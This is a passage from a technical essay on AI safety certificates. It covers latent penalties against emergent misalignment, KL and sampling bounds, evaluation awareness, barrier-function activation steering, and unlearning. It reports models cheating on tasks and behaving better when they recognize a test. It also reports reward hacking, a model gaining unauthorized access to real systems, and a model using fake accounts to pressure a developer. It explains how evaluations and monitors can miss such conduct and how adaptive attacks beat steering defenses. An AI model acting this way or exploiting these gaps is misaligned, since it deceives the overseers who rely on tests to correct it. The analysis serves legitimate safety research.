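They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. In one test, they gave both models the same prompt and replaced the misaligned model's prompt activations at a single layer with the original model's. This reduced misalignment more at layers before 20 than at layer 20 or later. In the other test, they replaced the layer-20 activation of each new token as the misaligned model wrote its answer. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and only 2 percent refusals. Layers 21 to 32 still had their retrained weights, so those weights couldn't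 produce the misalignment on their own. Something in the layer-20 activations was necessary, but the test doesn't show which features were responsible because the patch replaced the whole vector.

To look for those features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search for influential latents, comparing the original model with the one in which misalignment had returned. They scored each latent by how much steering with it could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. The 20 latents in the new set averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the old set, so the model still had features at layer 20 that could control misalignment, though less strongly. Penalizing a combined set of 100 latents from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the long training.

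This result supports the explanation that coverage was incomplete, but it doesn't show that training had used the new latents to get around the constraint. The combined set was five times as large as the original, and in the one-epoch experiments the number of latents mattered more than where they came from. A hundred latents from the first search might have worked just as well.

The penalty also applies only to the financial training examples, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the 20 latents stayed within their limits on the general questions. If they rose there, patching at layer 20 would also have removed the effect. Measuring these latents on the general questions would help distinguish this possibility from rerouting through other features.

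### The least-resistance argument

Some interpretability researchers argue that a constraint doesn't have to withstand every possible attack, because gradient descent favors solutions that are easy to reach. If the unwanted behavior is the only way to do well on the task, training will keep pushing wherever the constraint is weak. But if another solution fits the data about equally well, the constraint only has to make the unwanted one harder to reach. Steering training toward one of two good solutions should therefore be easier than blocking the only one.

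Suppose a model can learn to give bad financial advice by becoming generally malicious, which takes a change of size 2 in its weights, or by becoming bad at finance alone, which takes a change of size 3. Without a constraint, training would tend to find the malicious solution because it takes a smaller change. A penalty equivalent to more than 1 extra unit of change would make the narrow solution easier to reach. But if the model can also become malicious through features the penalty doesn't cover, with a change of size 2.5, even an infinite penalty won't lead training to the narrow solution. The constraint has to bring the weight change plus the penalty above 3 for every malicious solution.

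Emergent misalignment seems to have this structure. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found general misalignment to be more stable than narrow misalignment and to require smaller weight changes. A constraint therefore has to overcome training's existing tendency toward the wrong solution, and that tendency may return when the constraint ends.

BLOCK-EM's one-epoch results fit the argument well, since the model learned the narrow task without most of the misalignment. The long-training results fit less well. Misalignment returned even though the narrow solution was still available and the model had already learned most of it, so a constraint that redirects training for one epoch may not do so for five. The two solutions may never have been quite equally good, and further training on the same 5,900 examples may have gradually favored the general one. No experiment has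 tested this explanation directly.

The output-side evidence supports the argument more clearly. Ackermann and colleagues used a judge that gave scores from 1 to 5, so a correct solution could score as highly as a trick, and a KL penalty was enough to prevent most of the reward hacking. On problems the model can't solve, however, a trick may be the only way to get a high score. With a heavy-tailed reward, no honest response scores as highly as the most overrated responses. The KL penalty offers the least protection when no honest response can earn an equally high score.

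If the argument is right, preventative steering should keep working longer than a penalty, because it reduces the pressure toward the trait instead of opposing it. Running it for as many epochs as BLOCK-EM used would test this.

### Robust control and the missing bound

Robust control is the branch of control theory that designs for the worst case. It usually assumes that a disturbance is unknown but stays within a stated limit. Take the system

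x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + w(k)

and suppose that the disturbance w is always between −0.1 and 0.1. If x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, it stays there forever, even if an opponent who knows the whole system chooses w at every step. Robust control can therefore handle an adversary, provided that the adversary respects the limit. If w can be 0.5, x can approach 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

For a reward, the corresponding assumption is that the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than some amount c. A model that maximizes the proxy would then get at most 2c less true reward than the best possible model. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because many realistic cases of reward hacking include situations where the difference can be arbitrarily large. Their correlation condition instead limits the proxy's average error over the reference model's behavior.

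*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies worst-case design to this weaker condition by training a model to do as well as possible under the least favorable reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five test environments, this method achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But the correlation doesn't limit the reward in situations that the reference model never reaches, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. A language model gives every response some probability, so in principle the condition covers every response, but it limits the error very little for extremely rare ones.

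BLOCK-EM has a similar gap because it leaves some features unconstrained. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, so if general misalignment helps fit the data, training can recreate it through those features and avoid the penalty. A random change to the weights would be unlikely to do this.

Developers can extend a constraint to cover gaps that training exposes. Dandapanthula and colleagues collect expert labels on responses from a model trained against the flawed judge, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu add latents from the model in which misalignment returned. Each round can close gaps that have already appeared. Outside simplified models, neither method limits what new gaps a longer run might expose.

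## What does meeting an output constraint prove?

Meeting an output constraint can support a firm conclusion about a model's behavior, but only under assumptions about the prompts, the reference model and how developers measured the output. The conclusion and its assumptions together are called a certificate. Developers can get one from a limit on KL divergence, a series of tests without failures, or a statistical estimate of failures too rare to show up in tests. All three can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

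### A limit on KL divergence

Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful response to a prompt one time in a million, and the trained model's divergence KL(p‖r) over whole responses to that prompt is at most e nats. By the event inequality derived earlier, the trained model's probability p of giving the harmful response satisfies

p·ln(p / 0.000001) + (1−p)·ln((1−p) / 0.999999) ≤ e

If p is 0.76, the first term is 0.76 × 13.54 ≈ 10.29 and the second is 0.24 × (−1.43) ≈ −0.34. They add up to about 9.95, so a budget of 10 nats allows a probability of about 76 percent. If p is 0.095, the terms are about 1.09 and −0.09. They add up to about 1, so a budget of 1 nat allows a probability of about 9.5 percent.

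A developer might instead want to keep p below one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times the reference rate. The first term is then 0.00001 × ln 10 ≈ 0.000023 and the second is about −0.000009, so the budget is only 0.000014 nats.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.000014 | 0.001% |

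These figures are upper limits. Most training runs won't use the whole budget to make one harmful response more likely, but the certificate can't rule this out. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response uses 5 nats, which allows p to be as high as 41 percent. Long conversations use up the budget even faster. At 13.8 nats the limit on p reaches 100 percent, so an agent that diverges by 1 nat at each of 14 steps has no useful guarantee for the whole task.

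The certificate also doesn't rule out any fault the reference model already has. If the reference complies with 1 percent of disguised harmful requests, an exact copy has a KL divergence of zero from it and complies just as often. Even a failure rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 failures in a billion queries.

Developers also need to know the reference's failure rate, which they usually have to estimate from tests. If testing shows only that the reference fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, a budget of 1 nat allows the trained model to fail up to about 22 percent of the time. A tiny divergence is also hard to measure, because a rare response that contributes to it may never appear in the sample.

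### A run of tests without failures

Sampling doesn't need a reference model. If a model fails at rate f, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1−f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3 / n

because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n on prompts drawn in the same way.

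Consider a model that will answer a billion queries.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

The test in the last row requires three times as many trials as the model will have real queries, yet a failure rate of one in a billion would still give a 63 percent chance of at least one failure across those queries. Showing that this chance is at most 5 percent would take about 58 billion trials without a failure.

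The trials must also be independent. Running each of 1,000 prompts 100 times produces 100,000 responses, but if failures are concentrated on a few unusual prompts, the test is closer to 1,000 independent trials than to 100,000.

A weaker bound still holds when real prompts differ somewhat from test prompts. If no kind of prompt is more than W times as common in use as in the test, the bound becomes 3W/n. Suppose a jailbreak makes up one in ten million test prompts, then spreads online and becomes one in a thousand real prompts. W is then at least 10,000, so a million clean trials guarantee, at best, a failure rate below 3 percent. No value of W is large enough to cover a type of prompt that the test could never have included.

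Finally, the limit assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(d·n), and developers may not know d. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a serious case. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

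### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of an output without waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token across a given distribution of input texts.

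They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then gives each one less weight to correct for how much the search favored it. The other approach extrapolates from activations. One such method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), collects the model's final vectors on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that favors the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 real activations give a million artificial ones. QLD counts how many of these would produce the target.

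On two small transformers, one importance sampling method had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2 over eight input distributions. QLD had errors of 3.8 and 4.9, and guessing the same probability for every token gave 6.5 and 6.9. The error measure, Itakura–Saito loss, penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to an estimate about five times too low or 24 times too high. Such estimates might help a developer compare two models, but they are too rough to certify that a failure rate is below a strict limit.

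In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found problems with both approaches at probabilities between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. With importance sampling, often none of the sampled inputs produced the target token, so the estimate was zero. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate the probability, because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent when they may not be. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have for a real rare failure.

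Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages, starting with a population of activations. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies around while keeping them plausible under a statistical model of ordinary activations. If each stage keeps a tenth of the population, nine stages reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

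When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best existing one on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer trying to rule out a catastrophe might reasonably prefer overestimates.

These experiments are much simpler than the safety problem. They used models with at most four layers, and the rare event was a single token, whereas a harmful answer can be worded in many ways and run to hundreds of tokens. The staged method also relies on a statistical model of the activations that real inputs produce, and that model may be least accurate for very unusual inputs.

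Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over queries instead. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives the unwanted output, which can be far too small to show up in samples. They then forecast Q(n), the highest such probability to expect among n queries. Their main method assumes a power law, which we can write as

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−a)

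It estimates the constants a and c by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

The forecast can be very sensitive to the slope. Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a 0.0045 percent chance of producing the output, so that −ln Q is 10. The forecast chance for the worst of a billion queries is then about 0.7 percent if the slope a is 0.05, and about 8 percent if a is 0.1. Jones and colleagues warn that chance variation in the test set affects their forecasts, and that the test set may be too small to capture the extreme cases. A curve fitted to ordinary queries also can't predict a failure that depends on a trigger absent from those queries, as in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma.

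### When the model recognizes the test

Even a perfect sample of test behavior may poorly predict how a model behaves in use. A model might represent internally that a conversation is a test, respond more carefully as a result, and never mention the test in its output. Researchers call such a representation evaluation awareness. It is one reason identical outputs don't guarantee identical internal states.

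The effect on the sampling bound is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction a of the trials as tests and never fails in those. If recognition is unrelated to how dangerous the prompt is, the limit on its failure rate elsewhere becomes

f = 3 / ((1−a)·n)

If a model behaves well in a million trials, it hardly matters if it recognized a quarter of them as tests, but if it recognized 99.9 percent, the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior rises to 0.3 percent. The real situation could be worse, because scenarios that tempt a model into serious misbehavior may be the easiest to recognize. If the model recognizes all of them, no number of clean trials puts a limit on how often it would misbehave in similar situations outside the test.

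A KL certificate has the same gap if the model distinguishes the prompts used to measure the divergence from real ones.

The most detailed evidence that models recognize tests without mentioning them comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026). The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the resulting descriptions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

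Anthropic's researchers applied this tool, called an NLA, to seven tests of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description of the activation at each one. If a grading model found that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, they counted the response as aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of the 186 descriptions they labeled by hand. A separate grader checked whether the response itself mentioned a test.

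For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used real conversations, including some that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. The method flagged two of 50 internal programming sessions, both about designing evaluations, so the researchers took about 5 percent as the noise level. That level is uncertain, since two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

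Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, no response mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports measured awareness of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

In one alignment test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one response, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A developer reading only the text would have counted the response as straightforward evidence of good behavior.

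Nobody can check these descriptions against a known record of what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether measured awareness changed when it should:

- **Tests against real use:** awareness was generally higher in tests than in real conversations.
- **Steering:** they added a vector computed from the difference between prompts that mentioned testing and matched prompts that didn't. On all six tests they tried, steering toward awareness raised the measurement and steering away lowered it, even where responses never mentioned a test.
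- **Realistic prompts:** they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness was equal or lower on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these checks are good evidence that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness. They don't show how common awareness is, because the descriptions often contain false details and the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. In the blackmail test, the tool found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage that mentioned it. Even descriptions of tokens next to that passage didn't refer to a test. A developer therefore can't use the measured rate as the value of *a* in the formula above.

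The awareness measurements also don't show that Opus 4.6 would have behaved differently in real use. A small experiment on a newer model gives more direct evidence on that question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of one task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

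The author calls these results tentative, and they come from one artificial task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws, though it had almost never cheated in most environments built to catch cheating. Its good score in those environments may therefore overstate how honestly it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers with access to the same models can disagree about such results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, which used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. Cotra (2026) similarly says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*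 that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

A model that thinks it is in a test or simulation may take actions it would otherwise avoid, so a test can overstate a risk as well as understate it. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems.

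Developers can reduce the problem by studying real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, simulated deployment, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring real conversations avoids the difference between test prompts and real ones, but it finds failures only after they happen.

### What this evidence supported in practice

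Anthropic has used evidence of this kind to argue that its models pose little risk. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the company's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, the model in the NLA audit. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how well its alignment assessment could detect misbehavior, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment. The assessment had also missed some less serious misbehavior. METR called for a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

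Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models, including Mythos 5. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases the latter claim partly on experience with earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and the alignment assessment. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

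In October, METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, like the report's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

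The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while it was checking their text.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. It also depends on tests of what current models can do, and a model that recognized such a test could deliberately do badly. Anthropic lists hidden capabilities and sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

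## What does meeting an internal constraint prove?

In control theory, meeting an internal constraint can prove that a system will stay safe indefinitely. For language models, the proofs that accompany some steering methods cover at most a learned measurement of the activations, such as a probe's score, so developers still have to test whether the text is safe. A limit on activations can guarantee something about token probabilities, but only if it covers the whole activation vector and the later layers don't amplify changes too much.

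### Barrier functions

Engineers can describe a safe region with a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside it. The function is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region, the controller has some permitted input for which

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − a)·h(x(k))

where a is a constant above 0 and no greater than 1. If h is at least zero now, so is the right-hand side, and h is therefore at least zero at the next step. The same argument then applies to every later step. If h starts at 1 and a is 0.2, h can fall to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, but it can never become negative. The region is a control invariant set.

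The car from an earlier section, whose speed can fall by at most 1 at each step, shows how to choose h. From a whole-number speed v, it needs v(v+1)/2 meters to stop, so we can use

h = distance to the wall − v(v+1)/2

Braking as hard as possible leaves h unchanged, because the car gets v meters closer to the wall and its stopping distance shrinks by v meters. So at least one input always satisfies the condition. Suppose the car is 20 meters from the wall and moving at 4 meters per step, so that h is 10, and let a be 0.5. The driver can coast for one step, which lowers h to 6. Coasting for a second step would lower h to 2, below the minimum of 3, so the driver has to brake.

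Distance alone would be a bad choice for h, because it can still be positive when the car is moving too fast to stop in time.

The proof requires a correct model of the system, a correct safe region and an accurate measurement of the state. If the brakes are weaker than the engineer thinks, or the sensor overestimates the distance, the car can hit the wall even though the calculated h was never negative.

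In a language model with fixed weights, measurement is easy because a developer can read every activation. The developer also knows the exact computation, although no simple formula predicts how a change at one layer will affect the text. The hardest requirement to meet is defining the safe region. Nobody knows how to write down which activations lead to harmful text, so researchers have to learn the region from examples.

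### Learned boundaries in language models

The simplest proof is for the method that Cheng and colleagues call LiSeCo, which limits the probability of toxicity that a probe assigns at each layer. For an activation x, the probe calculates a score s = w·x, and the probability it assigns is

1 / (1 + eˢ)

If the probability is above the limit p, LiSeCo adds a multiple of w that raises s to exactly ln(1/p − 1), where the probability equals p. It follows algebraically that the probe's reading after the correction is never above p. This doesn't require predicting what the model will do, because LiSeCo corrects each layer separately as the computation reaches it.

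The proof covers the probes' scores but not the text the model writes. The probes classified about 86 to 90 percent of held-out comments correctly. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on prompts that had led the uncontrolled models to write toxic text. The probe scores stayed below p, as the proof guarantees. But when a separate classifier judged the text, the share of toxic continuations stayed at or below p for Mistral-7B but not for Llama-3-8B or Pythia-6.9B. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the classifier's was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia.

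Lowering p reduced toxicity, and at p = 0.01 the method did about as well on Llama as instruction tuning. The test used only 25 to 37 prompts per model. Steering may also make the probes less reliable, because it moves every flagged activation exactly onto the boundary, and the probes were not trained on activations altered this way.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses several linear limits at once. A small network turns the activation into a list of features f, and each limit has the form φ·f ≤ ξ. Together the limits enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces, so the method is called SaP, for "safety polytope". SaP learns the faces from texts labeled safe or unsafe. When an activation falls outside the polytope, SaP searches for a nearby activation inside it.

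SaP has a weaker guarantee than LiSeCo. Its search takes only a few optimization steps and finds an approximate solution, so the corrected activation may not satisfy even the learned limits. SaP is based on a theorem about decision-making under constraints, which shows how to build a conservative safe region from examples of safe behavior. But computing that region is intractable with thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues trained a classifier instead. The classifier was right on 84 to 91 percent of test examples, depending on the model, and it isn't guaranteed to err on the side of caution.

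Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replaced the flat faces with curved ones and applied the barrier condition. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to give positive values for activations from safe responses and negative values for activations from unsafe ones. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening. If b is the value of one such network, the method makes the smallest change to the activation at layer 20 that satisfies

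∇b·u + α·b ≥ 0

where u is the step from the previous token's activation to the corrected one, ∇b is the gradient of b, and α sets how strong the correction is.

Several learned barriers can be combined into one:

B = −(1/κ) · ln Σ exp(−κ·b(i))

B is never larger than the smallest b(i), so if B is at least zero, the activation satisfies every barrier. Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition for B. In one experiment, they trained 14 separate barriers, one for each category of risk. The unprotected model gave harmful answers 22.8 percent of the time. A single barrier reduced that rate to 4.7 percent on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9 percent.

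Tran and colleagues also prove that an activation that starts in the learned region stays there. The proof assumes that activations move from token to token exactly as the controller directs, but the model computes each new activation from the text and its weights. Tran and colleagues treat this assumption as an approximation that is good for one step, and they check the barrier again at every token.

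The barrier condition is also mild for an activation outside the learned safe region. In the main experiments α was 0.01, which requires the violation to shrink by only about 1 percent per token. After 100 tokens, 37 percent of it could remain. So an activation can satisfy the condition throughout a response without ever entering the region.

The measured results are better than you would expect from the theorem alone. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The ordinary attacks used nine methods that also appeared in the barriers' training data, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was optimized against the defended model and was not used in training.

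| Model | Ordinary, no defense | Ordinary, SaP | Ordinary, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defense | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

On Gemma, no ordinary attack succeeded, but more than half of the adaptive ones did. The theorem applies equally to both kinds, so the difference must come from how well the learned barrier and the approximate dynamics match what the model actually does. The theorem assumes that match.

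A stronger correction protects the model better but makes it less useful. With α = 1, the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen only 2.7 percent of the time. But the model refused 77 percent of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal, compared with 28 percent originally, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 percent. Even at α = 0.01, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. SaP and two simpler steering methods caused about the same drop.

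Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, go further than the other three in modeling how the network responds. They approximate each layer by a linear function, so their controller can account for how a change at one layer affects the next. The controller aims to bring the strength of a feature to a target value. It is a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical design that balances the squared distance from the target against the squared size of the corrections. The feature's direction is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and toxic ones.

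They prove a bound on how far the activations can be from the intended path at layer k. In simplified form, it is

error(k) ≤ initial error carried forward + Σ A(i,k) · (m(i) + ½·c(i)·error(i)²)

The sum runs over the layers before k. A(i,k) is how much the steered layers between i and k amplify an error, m(i) is the mismatch between the intended path and what layer i would do by itself, and c(i) measures how nonlinear layer i is. If the steered layers shrink errors fast enough, the bound gets tighter from layer to layer.

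Skifstad and colleagues computed a numerical bound by estimating each c(i) from the largest value they saw in sampled runs of Gemma-2-2B. The bound held at every layer in ten test runs. But an unusual input could have a larger c(i) than any in the sample, so the numerical bound is an estimate, not a proof. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the intended path, but the steering rule responds only to the part along the feature's direction.

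In tests, the rule cut the share of toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B from 5.1 to 0.1 percent. Steering toward truthfulness raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of truthful answers from 57 to 87 percent, while its general knowledge score fell from 83 to 75 percent. The theorem doesn't imply any of these figures, since it covers only the activations.

### An exact boundary that failed in the image

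In some image generation tasks, the developer can write down the safe region exactly. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) adds a controller to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. In one experiment, part of a generated bedroom had to match a given picture of a window, within a small tolerance for each pixel.

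Random noise doesn't satisfy such a constraint, so the method starts with an allowance:

h̃ = h + ε

The allowance ε starts large enough for the noise to count as safe and shrinks to zero by the last step. If the controller keeps h̃ from falling faster than the barrier condition permits, h̃ is never negative. At the last step h̃ equals h, so the finished image satisfies the constraint.

The conditions for this proof are unusually good. The developer chooses h, and the program has access to the full state. The program also generates the random noise, so the controller receives each noise value before responding to it. The proof still has a gap because the program solves a linear approximation of the barrier condition, and Gadginmath and colleagues have no bound on the accumulated error. Even so, every constrained sample in their main experiments satisfied its constraint, including in the robot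 movement experiments, where the unconstrained controller broke a limit on jerkiness an average of 14 times per episode.

They then tried Stable Diffusion v1.5, which generates a compressed code z of 16,384 numbers, called a latent, rather than pixels. A decoder D expands z into an image with 786,432 color values, so the constraint became h(D(z)) ≥ 0. This time a distinct patch appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colors and blended into the room.

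The final latent probably didn't satisfy the condition h(D(z)) ≥ 0. That condition applies to the decoded image, so the window would have matched if the latent had satisfied it. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the decoder, because different latents can produce similar images and the decoder adds errors of its own, but this can't be the full explanation. The linear approximation may be poor for something as complicated as a decoder, or perhaps no latent produces that exact window. The constraints may also have conflicted, because one number in a latent affects many pixels, whereas when the model works on pixels, each pixel's constraint involves only its own three color values.

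Learned boundaries failed here too. The researchers used neural classifiers as barriers against inappropriate content, but the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the controller did nothing.

### From activations to token probabilities

In a language model, the layers after a constraint act as the decoder. Suppose a constraint at layer 20 keeps the trained model's activations within a distance d of the reference model's, measured over all token positions together. Suppose also that the later layers are frozen and amplify any difference by at most a factor L. Then no logit can differ from the reference model's by more than L·d.

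The log-probability of token i is

ln p(i) = q(i) − ln Σ exp(q(j))

The first term is the token's own logit, which moves by at most L·d. If every logit moves by at most L·d, the sum of their exponentials changes by a factor of at most e^(L·d), so its logarithm also moves by at most L·d. The log-probability therefore moves by at most 2·L·d.

This guarantee is much stronger for rare tokens than a KL limit. If L·d is 0.05, no token's probability can change by a factor of more than e^0.1, or about 1.11. A token with a probability of one in a million under the reference model stays below 1.11 in a million. The same limit on activations keeps the KL divergence at each token to at most ½·(L·d)², which is 0.00125 nats. A developer who knew only this KL figure would have to allow for the rare token's probability rising to about 270 in a million.

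These factors multiply across tokens, so the probability of any n-token response can change by a factor of up to e^(2·L·d·n). To keep this factor below 2 over 500 tokens, L·d must be below about 0.0007.

L is likely to be large. If each of 12 later layers can amplify a difference by a factor of 1.5, together they can amplify it by a factor of about 130. If each can double it, the factor is 4,096. With L at 130, the activations would have to stay within about 0.000005 of the reference. The usual effect is much smaller than the bound allows, because real changes rarely line up with the most sensitive direction at every layer, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

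We can avoid L if the system is noisy. In a diffusion model, each step adds random noise. If a quantity has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, shifting it by d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²) nats between its old and new distributions. By the data-processing inequality, later steps can't increase that divergence. Gadginmath and colleagues use this to bound how far their controller can move the distribution of final images. An ordinary language model adds no noise to its activations, so even a tiny shift could, in principle, have a large effect later.

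This kind of bound fails if training also changes the later layers, or if the constraint covers only part of the activation vector, such as a probe's reading or 20 SAE latents.

The bound on the distance d must also hold for the prompt in question. A penalty like LDIFS keeps activations close to the original model's on average over the fine-tuning examples, but a prompt with a hidden trigger could still produce a large d.

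### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Some unlearning methods, such as RMU, train a model to forget a dangerous subject by changing the activations that hazardous text produces. Low training loss then shows that the activations have changed on texts like those in the training set, but not that the knowledge is gone.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original model to find out how the training had lowered test scores and whether the knowledge was still there. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

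The usual test of unlearning asks multiple-choice questions and checks whether the model picks the right letter. Some unlearned models got only about 25 percent right, no better than guessing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a second test that removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

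According to 凤凰网, the knowledge was hidden in the models in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text in the input disrupts the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. In others, the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and later layers suppress it. The models that did best on the usual test were in the first group, so a good score was little evidence that the facts had been removed.

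The new test also has limits. The wording of a question can give away the answer, so a model might rank some answers correctly without knowledge of the subject. The nine models that failed the test may have lost the knowledge, or they may retain it in a form the test doesn't detect.

Tests of outputs alone support the same conclusion. A Microsoft Research post by Hughes (2026), *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten certain information on standard tests, but not when researchers used reworded questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That maximum may not be typical.

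### Proofs from understanding the mechanism

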